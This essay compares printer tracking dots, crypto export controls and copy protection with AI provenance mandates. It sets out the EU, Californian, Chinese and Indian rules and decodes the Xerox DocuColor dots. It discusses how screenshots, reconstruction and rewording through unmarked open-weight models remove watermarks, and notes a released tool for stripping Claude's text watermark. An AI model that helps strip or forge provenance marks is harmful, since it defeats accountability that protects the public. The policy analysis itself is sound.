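# Printer tracking dots, cryptography export controls and copy protection as precedents for mandatory AI provenance

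## What AI provenance marks are and why older technologies are compared with them

An AI provenance mark is a machine-readable sign, attached to or embedded in a piece of content, that an AI system produced or altered it. Some companies that offer image generators and chatbots add these marks voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act and a similar California law now require providers to add them. Both requirements took effect on 2 August 2026, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow. Such a legal duty, or provenance mandate, raises a question about state power as much as about software: can a government make nearly all AI output identifiable when some producers do not want it to be?

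Governments and industries have tried to control copying and communication before. Makers of colour printers added codes to printed pages that identify the machine that printed them. Photocopiers are designed not to copy banknotes. The United States for years required licences to export strong encryption, and record companies and film studios put copy protection on discs and files. Supporters and opponents of AI marks both cite these cases, often drawing opposite conclusions.

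### Signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Lawmakers have used the word "watermark" loosely. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU, dating from January 2022 to January 2025, and found that the term covered both hidden patterns and visible labels. Five bills used it without defining it. One Pennsylvania bill seemed to refer to a visible stamp over 30% of the content. This looseness matters because the several kinds of machine-readable mark fail in different circumstances.

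Signed metadata is a record of origin stored in a file beside the content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Collomosse and Parsons (2024) describe how it works in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*; both work on provenance at Adobe, which founded the coalition. The record, or manifest, can list who made an image, with what tool and from which earlier images. It also contains a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the pixels that changes if any pixel changes. The toolmaker signs the whole record with a secret key, so nobody can edit it or move it to another picture without breaking the signature, but anyone can delete the record.

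A watermark is part of the content. In an image, it is a pattern of pixel changes too faint to see. In text, the generator favours some near-equivalent words over others in a pattern that a detector, usually holding a secret key, can recognise. With fingerprinting, the provider stores a compact description of each output, leaving the output unchanged, and later compares suspect copies against the stored descriptions.

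Suppose someone asks a commercial image generator for a photograph of a flooded hospital, and the provider uses all of these methods. The file leaves the provider with a signed manifest and a watermark, and the provider stores a fingerprint in its database. The user then takes a screenshot, which the phone saves as a new file with the visible picture but no manifest. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* lists screenshots, format conversion and re-saving among the ordinary kinds of handling that destroy signed metadata. The user posts the screenshot on a social platform, which shrinks and recompresses it. The manifest might have been lost even if the user had posted the original file, since Collomosse and Parsons report that in 2024 every social media site routinely stripped this metadata.

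The watermark is more likely to survive. In the system that Collomosse and Parsons built, a browser extension reads an identifier from the watermark in the posted picture, uses it to look up where the manifest is stored, and fetches a copy. It then compares the fingerprint recorded in the manifest with the picture, so that a watermark copied from another image fails the check. If the two match, the extension shows the reader where the picture came from. The system has to look up the manifest in a database because a watermark can hold so little data. Their TrustMark scheme embeds 100 bits, of which 28 are used to correct up to four errors. The other 72 are enough for 2⁷² different identifiers but far too few for a manifest, or even for a digital signature.

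A fingerprint can still identify an image that has lost its watermark. Adobe computes fingerprints for many millions of images a day from its Firefly generator. But fingerprint matching is inexact, and a browser cannot sensibly look up every unmarked picture, because the queries would overload the service and expose what people read. A search also finds only images whose fingerprints a provider chose to store.

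This chain of recovery works well against careless platforms but less well against removal (making the mark undetectable while keeping the content useful) and forgery (putting a genuine-looking mark on content that its supposed source did not make). Collomosse and Parsons accept that attackers can strip invisible watermarks by reconstructing the image, and they expect forgers to practise against any detector the public can run. A study for the European Commission (2026) concluded that no available technique is a complete solution in all contexts.

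Even an intact mark shows less than many readers will assume. Anthropic now watermarks text from new models of its chatbot Claude. As United Nations University points out, a positive result means that a passage went through Claude at some stage, perhaps only for proofreading. A negative result may mean that a person wrote the passage, but it may also mean that the text came from an older model, was very short or had been paraphrased.

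### Hosted services and open-weight models

The flooded hospital came from a hosted service, an AI system that runs on its provider's own computers. All output passes through the provider's code before the user sees it, so the provider can mark all of it. Anthropic's marks apply even when customers reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A regulator who can compel a few such companies has a point of control, meaning a firm or device that most output must pass through, so a rule can be enforced there.

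The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and change it. If the developer supplies the marking step as a separate piece of code, a user can leave it out. Closed software that runs on a user's own machine is an intermediate case. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* reports that a developer named Li reverse-engineered the image tools in Microsoft Paint and found that the program returns an error instead of a picture if the function that writes the invisible watermark fails. In open-source software, a user could delete that check.

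Some researchers have therefore tried to put the mark into the model. Farid (2023), a specialist in image forensics, suggested watermarking all the training data so that a generator would learn to reproduce the watermark. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* cites research in which watermarks built into the parameters of open text models withstood some editing of the output. A mandate would need watermarks that also withstand editing of the model, because anyone who has the parameters can change them.

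Responsibility is also harder to assign with open models. Fábrega and colleagues note that the creator of an open model and the host of a modified version may be different parties, so it is unclear who answers for an unlabelled picture. Unmarked models also make the marks on hosted models less effective. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, observes that a person could have a watermarked text reworded by a less capable model that isn't required to mark its output. The reporter Thomas Claburn, quoted in Tsai's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content* (2026), thinks Anthropic's marks may make open-weight models more appealing to customers who would rather not disclose their use of AI. If his prediction is right, a mandate could push the most reluctant users towards the tools it affects least.

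### Telling readers, tracing makers and denying a capability

Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* lists motives for marking AI content, including preventing spam, scams and non-consensual pornography, and keeping university admissions honest. No single mechanism serves all of these. A teacher with a suspicious essay already knows who submitted it and needs to learn only whether AI wrote it. A label does little for the victim of a pornographic fake, since viewers may already know the image is fake. She needs to know who made it, or needed the generator to have blocked the request.

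Telling readers that content is synthetic, tracing its source and denying people a capability are separate aims. The first requires a mark that reaches the audience, but the mark need not identify anyone. Tracing requires an identifier and a record that links it to a person or a machine. Denying a capability means stopping people from doing something, either by withholding the product or by designing it to block the action.

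It takes very little engineering to turn a system that identifies AI-generated content into one that traces the person who made it. Farid noted in 2023 that an image watermark has room for a unique user ID as well as a code for the generating software. The watermark that Li found in Paint embeds a server-issued identifier in the pixels, and whoever runs such a server could in principle log which account received which identifier. *Watermarking & generative AI*, by the digital-rights organisation Access Now, describes marks that identify the model as somewhat less dangerous than marks that identify the person, which could help authorities find dissidents and whistleblowers.

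Enforcing a labelling rule can also move it towards denial. If some producers will not mark their output, a government that insists on near-complete coverage has to act against unmarked generators or the tools that remove marks. Seven of the 43 documents that Fábrega and colleagues studied would have forbidden removing marks. The researchers warn that image compression, or software that tidies the spaces in a text, can remove a mark by accident, and that people who test watermarks have to remove them on purpose.

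The older technologies had different aims. Printer tracking dots help investigators find the machine that printed a page, but are of no use to its ordinary readers. Export rules on encryption were meant to keep strong products out of foreign hands. Copy protection mostly blocked copying, although studios also used watermarks to trace leaks. The banknote systems stop people from using their own copiers and editing software to reproduce banknotes. None of these measures was mainly intended to inform the general public where something came from, which is the stated purpose of most AI mandates. Their success or failure therefore does not directly show whether an AI mandate will work.

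### Who draws the comparisons

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case for following a precedent. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called AI systems that can pass for human "counterfeit people" and argued that the law should forbid both making them and passing them along. His model was the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings printed on many banknotes. He conceded that the banknote system is not foolproof but thought it too costly for almost anyone to defeat. Under his proposal, AI developers would embed a similar pattern in their output, and makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that interrupts fake messages with a warning. Dennett wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling the watermarks, and he wanted developers held liable for their products and for whatever those products produce.

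One weakness of the analogy is that central banks want the pattern on their genuine notes, whereas Dennett's watermark would go on counterfeits and the counterfeiters would have to apply it. His scheme also needs cooperation from both the developers who embed the pattern and the manufacturers whose devices react to it. It is also uncertain whether EURion is what makes image software reject banknotes. Murdoch, in *Software Detection of Currency*, ran automated tests on such software and describes EURion as what people initially took to be the trigger. The software's makers keep the real method secret, which is hard to do with a mark that every reader's browser should be able to check.

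Critics of mandates more often cite copy protection, or digital rights management (DRM). Under C2PA, editing software uses a secret key to sign a record of each change. If the software runs on a user's own computer, the key has to stay hidden from the user, who could otherwise sign false claims in the manufacturer's name. The anonymous essay *C2PA is just a stalking horse for DRM* (Low Entropy, 2023) argues that this is what DRM does, since it hides information from the owner of a computer. In *Digital Rights Management (DRM) doesn't work*, the blogger Alec Muffett applied the point to an early draft of a Californian bill, AB 853, which would have barred large platforms from stripping provenance data. Muffett argued that the private messenger Signal would end up breaking the law because it compresses images and avoids adding metadata. EFF's *The Dangers of California's Legislation to Censor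 3D Printing* makes the DRM comparison about a related proposal, a 2026 bill that would make it a misdemeanour to disable mandatory blocking software in a 3D printer.

*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) cites a form of copy protection, the verification system of Blu-ray discs, as a model for signing real photographs and recordings inside the camera instead of marking synthetic ones. Muffett and EFF also prefer marks on authentic material, with good reason, since a news publisher wants to keep a mark that shows its pictures are authentic. But the approach has a weakness familiar from copy protection. In *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Gillmor and Stanley (2024) point out that a forger can play a fake video on a good monitor and film it with a signing camera.

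Printer tracking dots serve as a warning about anonymity, because most owners did not know their printers contained a tracing system. Opponents of controls on AI models instead cite the 1990s disputes over cryptography export rules, arguing that a government can no more recall published model parameters than it could recall published encryption code. That comparison is more relevant to restricting open-weight models than to labelling, because the export rules did not require labels.

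### Tests for a precedent

These cases are so different that they can be compared only by asking the same questions about each, starting with who had to comply. A rule that binds a few manufacturers is far easier to enforce than one that binds the public. Twenty-six of the documents that Fábrega and colleagues collected put the duty to disclose on people who use AI tools, and only 14 put it on the providers.

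The next question is who could avoid the control. Circumvention includes removing a mark, using an unmarked tool and getting the product from somewhere else. The people who do it are not necessarily criminals. CREATe describes a developer, Guillaume Meyer, who released a tool to strip Claude's text watermark because he objected to how Anthropic had implemented it. EFF expects governments running disinformation campaigns to build their own unmarked generators.

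Provenance marks can also harm honest users. *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) introduces a report by the human-rights group WITNESS that sets out seven scenarios in which provenance records harm people who make or share content. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* reproduces one of them. A documentary maker films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press-freedom organisation. Her editing software attaches her account name to every export by default, so the clip carries her name even though she used no AI. The scenario is fictional and WITNESS broadly supports transparency rules, so it is better read as a warning about default settings than as evidence of how often people are harmed. Access Now gives the more everyday example of a dyslexic writer who uses a chatbot to make a text clearer and then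 meets prejudice because of the label.

The last point of comparison is the result, which depends on what was measured. The share of output that carries a mark and the share of readers who ever see a label are separate measures, and neither measures fraud or deception. In 2023, Low Entropy criticized how little independent research had examined whether provenance systems counter misinformation. A country could bring every hosted service into compliance and see no fall in fraud if the people committing it had moved to open-weight models.

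## What the laws of 2025 and 2026 require

Mandates are now in force in China (since 1 September 2025), India (since 20 February 2026), and the EU and California (both since 2 August 2026). All four put the main duty on companies that offer others tools for generating content. They differ in what they require of platforms that host the content, how far they allow authorities to trace its maker, and how they treat open-weight models.

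### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to providers, meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge. If the system generates audio, images, video or text, they must ensure its outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, "as far as this is technically feasible". Article 50(4), which covers visible labels, requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

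The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning. A provider that marks its output but offers no means of detecting the mark does not comply. The robustness requirement covers deliberate attacks as well as ordinary editing. But a provider need not adopt a technique that is undeveloped or unavailable, and it may take costs into account. A company has therefore not necessarily broken the law if an expert strips its watermark. The article requires a competent effort by current standards, which is easier to enforce than a requirement that marks be permanent.

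Much AI output falls outside the duty. Providers do not have to mark source code, single words, captions or messages that pass only between machines. They also do not have to mark the results of standard editing and minor alterations, which in the Commission's view include correcting grammar, translating a text and turning a black-and-white film into colour. They must mark a summary, and a photograph from which software has removed a person in a way that changes its meaning.

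New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add marks and detectors, a grace period that has just ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

Unlike printer codes, which were meant for tracing, the EU rule is meant for labelling. The European Commission says that Article 50(2) concerns how content was created, not who created it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for marking or detection.

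### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) does not prescribe a technique. The practical detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by six independent experts (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) and published on 10 June 2026. The code is based on the view that in most cases no single kind of mark can yet meet all four legal requirements. A company that signs the provider section therefore commits to attaching signed metadata to images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF, and to putting an imperceptible watermark in the content. It may also use fingerprinting, but cannot rely on it alone.

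Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark, and only in text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Many scam messages and fake product reviews are shorter than that. The drafters accept that watermarks in text are less reliable even above the threshold.

Signatories must also provide a free detector, as a public specification, software or an online service. Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never regulators, journalists, researchers or civil society organisations. For plain text, a signatory may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts, because weak results could mislead the public. Ordinary readers may therefore be unable to check an article for a watermark, even if the AI provider added one.

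Under the Code, marks should survive compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. They should also survive the "analogue hole", in which content leaves digital form and returns to it, as when someone prints and scans a picture or films a screen. Signatories must assess deliberate removal and copying of marks too. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate for any of these tests. Until authorities endorse common benchmarks, each company measures its system against internal benchmarks and industry practice, so two signatories could report success after tests of very different difficulty.

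A reader who finds an unfamiliar picture does not know whose detector to try. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common method for routing queries, build a shared detector, add a publicly readable signpost to the content that names the right detector, or use another method with a comparable result. Because anyone who can read the signpost can also try to erase or copy it, Bontcheva and colleagues require that the chosen solution include safeguards against misuse and not weaken the other watermarks.

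Signatories also promise to make best efforts to keep metadata already present in material users feed into their systems, to prohibit users from deliberately removing it, and not to offer tools designed to circumvent marks. Article 50 regulates providers and deployers, so the Code places no duty on others, such as Guillaume Meyer, an independent programmer who published a tool for removing Claude's text watermark.

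Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that decline are at a disadvantage. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note by a Portuguese law firm, records that the Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July 2026 and that the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, endorsed this the next day. Authorities will now check signatories mainly against the Code. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore likely to become the usual standard even for them.

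### Bare models, open-source systems and private users

The first draft of the Code suggested encoding marks in the weights of open-weight models, so that anyone who ran the model would produce marked output. In the final text, model developers are only "encouraged" to implement watermarking at the model level, and the Code defines that word to mean purely voluntary measures.

The final text makes two further allowances for software outside the provider's control. Most signatories must use their terms of use or documentation to forbid removing metadata. Providers of open-source systems and models need only alert users to this "best practice" in the documentation, since a binding prohibition could conflict with the freedom an open-source licence grants. The Code also relaxes the duty to keep signing keys confidential where a system runs locally and cannot hold a key securely. This exception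 is realistic, but it makes the signatures weaker evidence, because a user who extracts the key can sign false records.

Whether the AI Act applies to open-weight developers depends on whether they release a model or a system. A system is a usable product built around a model's parameters, with software that takes a request and returns a picture or text. The European Commission states that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, and that it does not cover free and open-source components, including models, unless they are systems in themselves. The Act exempts most open-source systems from its other rules but expressly keeps them subject to Article 50.

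Suppose a laboratory publishes the bare weights of an image model. It has no duty to mark anything, although the Commission encourages it to. One company then packages the weights as a free desktop program, and another runs them behind a website. Both companies are providers and must add marks. A private person uses the desktop program to fake a photograph of a flooded hospital and posts it on social media. The program should have marked the picture, but its user has no duty to label it. The guidelines include individuals who make deepfakes "in their personal capacity" and spread them on social media among their examples of purely personal use, which falls outside the Act. Other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation, still apply to these individuals.

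It is less clear whether someone who assembles a generator at home from published weights counts as a provider. The Act's definition includes natural persons who put a system into service under their own name, and the exclusion for private use removes only the duties of deployers. But the Commission's example of a provider that builds a system for its own use is a company or public authority. A court could decide either way, but the ruling would matter little in practice because no authority could routinely inspect what people run on their own computers. For open-weight models, the EU can therefore enforce its rule mainly against businesses that turn them into products.

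The guidelines address the models themselves in only one, indirect way. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk to mitigate those risks, and the Commission suggests that mitigation may include marking at the model level where appropriate. This is much weaker than a general requirement to release marked weights.

### Which open-weight developers have signed

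By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) had counted 103 signatories to the provider section. Several of them have released open-weight models, including Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, OpenAI, Cohere, Microsoft and Google, which publishes the Gemma models alongside its hosted services. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent, Stability AI and xAI have also released open weights but are not on the list.

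Companies that publish a model separately from any product may sign voluntarily for that model, and the commitments then apply to it as appropriate. The public list of signatories gives only names, so it does not show whether a company with both a hosted service and downloadable weights has accepted the commitments for both. A company missing from the list may still mark its output, and Article 50(2) binds it anyway if it offers a generating service in the EU. But where a developer has released only the weights, a signature would be one of the few commitments that regulators could hold it to, and several large developers have not signed.

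### California's duties on hosts, platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act began as SB 942 of 2024, a law much like the EU's, and the state has since extended it in ways that the EU has not. SB 942 required providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detector and to put a "latent" disclosure, which people cannot readily perceive, in images, video and audio. The law does not require marks in text. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. To the extent technically feasible, it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove".

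Another bill, SB 1000, amended the Act with immediate effect on 30 September 2026. According to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative system publicly accessible in California, however few users it has. The bill also removed the requirement to offer users a visible label. A provider may now direct people to a compliant third-party verification tool, which the blog The Build describes as the most important provision for small providers.

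The identifier makes tracing possible, although the law restricts it. The verification tool generally may not reveal personal information found in the content unless the person concerned has consented. But the section on latent disclosures in SB 1000, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), does not forbid a provider to keep its own record of which account received which identifier. Investigators who obtained that record could link an image to an account, much as they might link a printed page to a printer's buyer. Keeping such a record is harder to justify under the EU guidelines, which instruct providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose.

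The licence rules show that product controls are awkward to apply to models that people can copy. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 1000, the original approach required providers to bind licensees by contract to keep the system's capability to include latent disclosures, and to revoke the licence of anyone they knew had removed it. Revocation works for a hosted model, because the provider can cut off access, but it does little about a copy already on someone's computer.

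SB 1000 replaced these terms with a procedure. A provider must tell licensees about their duties. If the provider learns that an "identifiable" licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, including any copies, and to report which it has done. If the licensee does neither or fails to report, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. The provider has no duty to monitor licensees. This procedure may work against a company that openly builds a product on someone else's model, but an anonymous downloader will probably never receive a notice.

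California's most direct attempt to control open-weight models is in AB 853, the *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). From 1 January 2027, a website that offers the source code or weights of generative systems for download may not "knowingly" make available a system that does not put the required disclosures in its output. Most people get open models from a few large sites, so regulating those sites may be a way to control the models. None of the other three mandates imposes a comparable duty.

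The effect of this rule depends on what counts as placing a disclosure when the product is a set of downloadable weights. If the developer supplies a marking script with the weights, the package adds marks when someone runs it as supplied. Weights supplied alone add none unless the developer has trained a mark into them. It would be difficult for such a mark to meet the statute, which requires the time and date each item was created, because the weights stay the same from one picture to the next. On a strict reading, hosts that know the weights fall short would have to withdraw many image, video and audio models. If a removable script is enough, the rule would hardly affect people who want unmarked output. Under either reading, users could still turn to copies outside the reach of Californian courts.

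AB 853 also regulates the services that distribute content. From the same date, social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users must look for standard provenance data in the content they distribute. They must show users whether the data reliably indicates that the content came from an AI system or a camera, and let users inspect the data. They must not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. Alec Muffett feared that an early draft would cover the messaging app Signal. The enacted version covers messaging services that let a user send content to more than 100 people at once, but the words "knowingly" and "technically feasible" give them some protection.

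Manufacturers must offer a latent disclosure that names the device and the time of recording in cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from 2028. It must be on by default. California is thereby also promoting marks on authentic material, the approach that EFF and Muffett prefer. AB 853 set the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation for providers, platforms and camera makers. The clause on daily violations did not include hosting sites. One continuing violation would cost a provider about $1.8 million a year, far below the maximum EU fine.

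The EU AI Act contains no equivalent duty on platforms. A platform that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks, and notes that marks may help the largest ones meet separate duties to control systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. The lack of a duty is a serious gap, because the scheme depends partly on metadata and social media sites have often stripped C2PA metadata. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the three experts who led the provider section of the EU Code describe the European and Californian marking rules as aligned. That is fair for generators of images, video and audio, but the two laws differ on text and on everything that happens after generation.

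### China and India

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other state bodies issued in March 2025, apply to the services that generate content, the users who post it and the platforms that distribute it. Services must add visible labels in specified cases and put an implicit label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Users must declare synthetic content when they post it. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and, if it contains an implicit label, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no such label but the user declares the content to be synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces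 of generation, it labels the content as suspected.

Under the measures, a service may provide output without a visible label if a user requests it and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The service must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content, so a user who requests unlabelled output becomes easier to trace. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so, whereas the EU Code restricts such tools only for its signatories.

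India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The amendments cover realistic synthetic audio, images and video, but not plain text. A service that lets people create such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier for the service's own system. It may not let users remove the label or metadata. Large social media services must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic content. The government dropped an earlier proposal that labels fill at least 10% of an image.

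Both countries can put pressure on platforms as well as on generators. When an unmarked file comes from an open-weight model, the platform may still recognise it, or the user may declare it. But neither set of rules creates a separate duty to build marks into published weights. If a file has no mark and no honest declaration, the platform has to guess from the content. The European drafters judged the technique for doing this, forensic detection, too immature to satisfy the AI Act.

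### The free-speech objection in the United States

A mandate in the United States must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, relies on this principle to argue that California cannot make social media services "act as a mouthpiece" for the government by displaying mental health warnings, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. An AI label raises a similar concern if it interrupts a satirical film or suggests that the state regards a work as deceptive.

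Defenders of labels can reply that governments often require businesses to disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A hidden record of the software that made an image is factual and does not change what the audience sees. The reply is weaker outside advertising, because an AI picture may be its user's political or artistic expression, and it is uncertain whether courts would apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to a mark required on it.

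Courts have reached different results on two California laws. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a law against deceptive election deepfakes, which also required labels on parody. He found that the required label would have filled the screen of the plaintiff's video and obscured its message. Another district court refused to block a law that makes AI companies disclose what they used to train their models. xAI has appealed that ruling, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's reply that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency.

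Neither case decides whether the AI Transparency Act is valid. A rule that requires only a hidden mark is more likely to be upheld than the label requirement in *Kohls*, and California improved its position when it dropped the duty to offer a visible mark. The duties on platforms and model hosts are more open to challenge. Platforms have to display information to their users, which is closer to the compelled messages that NetChoice opposes. The ban on hosting non-compliant models restricts the distribution of software, so its opponents can argue that published code is protected speech.

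The four mandates distribute their duties as follows.

| Mandate | Who must mark or label | Who must preserve or read marks | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video; professional users must visibly label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Providers must offer detection; Code signatories must try to preserve metadata on inputs; the Commission only encourages platforms to keep marks | Bare models are outside the duty; open-source systems are covered; the Code encourages marking at the model level |
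| California: SB 942, AB 853 and SB 1000 | Providers of publicly accessible systems, for images, audio and video; camera makers from 2028 | Providers must offer a verification tool; large platforms must detect, show and not knowingly strip provenance data from 2027 | From 2027, hosting sites may not knowingly offer systems that do not place disclosures; licensees who remove the capability must restore it or stop using the system |
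| China: labelling measures of 2025 | Generating services, through metadata and, in specified cases, visible labels; users must declare synthetic posts | Platforms must check metadata and label confirmed, possible or suspected AI content | No separate duty to mark published weights |
| India: intermediary rules of 2026 | Services that let people create realistic synthetic images, audio or video | Large social media services must obtain declarations, check them and display labels | No separate duty to mark published weights |

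## The record of colour printers that mark every page

Most colour laser printers and photocopiers cover each colour page with a repeating pattern of yellow dots, each about a tenth of a millimetre wide. The dots encode the machine's serial number and, on many models, the date and time of printing. Manufacturers have added them for decades, but until 2004 hardly anyone outside the industry, the police and the central banks knew about them. The scheme resembles an AI provenance mandate more closely than the other precedents because the machines mark their output whether or not the user wants it.

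### From counterfeiting fears to a tracing system

The scheme grew out of a fear that cheap colour copying would let anyone counterfeit money. Peter Crean, a senior researcher at Xerox, told PC World in 2004 that the company had developed the technology about twenty years earlier to reassure officials. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Tech sleuths cracked the mysterious code* (2017), Xerox devised its own code and agreed to share information about it with the authorities, and other companies followed.

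By the 1990s these separate efforts had become an international system. *Tracking dots in printers*, a history based on US Federal Reserve and EU documents, traces it to a group of European central banks that later expanded to include Japan and North America and became known as SSG-2. The group negotiated with the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), which also represented non-Japanese manufacturers. The JBMA proposed a "voluntary arrangement", which seems to have begun in 1993. Each manufacturer made its machines print the dots and sent the JBMA a yearly list of its codes, which the JBMA compiled for law enforcement agencies.

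To trace a suspect banknote, police scanned it and ran a program called BITMAP. The manufacturers supplied the program on floppy disks, and it appears to have identified only the make of the machine. The police then wrote to a designated contact at that company, who identified the individual copier free of charge. By 1998, some 23 countries were receiving the disks.

The last step was to find the printer's owner. *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification*, by van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel, describes how a licensed laboratory extracts the code and the manufacturer then searches its own database for the owner. The search took longer if the manufacturer had sold the printer through intermediaries. According to a Dutch news report reposted by Indymedia UK (2005), police learned from the number which country and dealer had received the printer, and the dealer could then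 direct them to the shop that sold it. Because the dots never contained a name, tracing depended on sales records and could fail if someone had bought the printer second-hand for cash, even if every dot was legible.

### Why manufacturers complied without a known law

No known law required the dots. Schneier on Security's *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (2014) reports that no laws or regulations require printer companies to track users this way or prevent them from stopping. However, Anzuoni's *Tracing Paper* says that Japan was the first government to require traceable codes. It gives no source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the JBMA's description of its own scheme as voluntary.

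The manufacturers had good reasons to volunteer. If their products had become the standard tool for forging money, governments might have restricted or even banned them. According to industry insiders cited by Anzuoni, US officials made it clear that machines without traceable markings could be hard to sell in the country. *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (Schoen, 2007) quotes Xerox's German documentation for one model, which attributes its identification and banknote-recognition systems to the demands of "numerous governments". Schoen, a technologist at EFF, wondered whether governments had threatened import restrictions.

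Manufacturers also lost little by complying. Customers could not see the dots and did not know they had lost any privacy, so they had no reason to prefer an unmarked machine. The main competitors had joined the same arrangement, and a company that refused in order to protect its customers' privacy would have risked losing a large market.

In 1971, before colour printers marked their pages, activists raided a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent copies of its files to newspapers. According to Anzuoni, Xerox helped the FBI identify the copier as a Xerox 660 and supplied a list of customers who leased that model, but then decided not to cooperate further. The FBI had more than 200 agents on the case but never prosecuted anyone for the raid. A serial number on each page could have narrowed the search from every Xerox 660 to one machine.

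### Reading a DocuColor page

The best-understood code comes from Xerox's DocuColor line. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows that repeats across the page. The top row and the leftmost column serve only to catch reading errors. This leaves 14 columns of seven positions, or 98 bits, about as many as the TrustMark image watermark's 100. About four of the 14 columns typically went unused.

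Each column is a binary number. From the second row down, the positions are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the column's value is the sum of the positions that contain a dot. EFF's *DocuColor pattern interpretation* (2005), the source code of its decoding program, shows what each number means. The serial number is in columns 14 to 11, read from right to left, with two decimal digits in each column.

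A well-known example is a US National Security Agency (NSA) report leaked in 2017. A program from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) decoded its dots as a printing time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017 and a printer serial number of 29535218.

| Column | Meaning | Value | Positions with a dot | Dot in top row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Minute | 20 | 16, 4 | Yes |
| 5 | Hour | 6 | 4, 2 | Yes |
| 6 | Day | 9 | 8, 1 | Yes |
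| 7 | Month | 5 | 4, 1 | Yes |
| 8 | Year | 17 | 16, 1 | Yes |
| 11 | Serial number, digits 7 and 8 | 18 | 16, 2 | Yes |
| 12 | Serial number, digits 5 and 6 | 52 | 32, 16, 4 | No |
| 13 | Serial number, digits 3 and 4 | 53 | 32, 16, 4, 1 | Yes |
| 14 | Serial number, digits 1 and 2 | 29 | 16, 8, 4, 1 | Yes |

The top row makes the number of dots in every column odd. The minute column has two dots for its value, so the printer adds a third at the top, but column 12 already has three, so the printer adds none. Column 1 likewise makes the number of dots odd in each of the seven rows below the top one.

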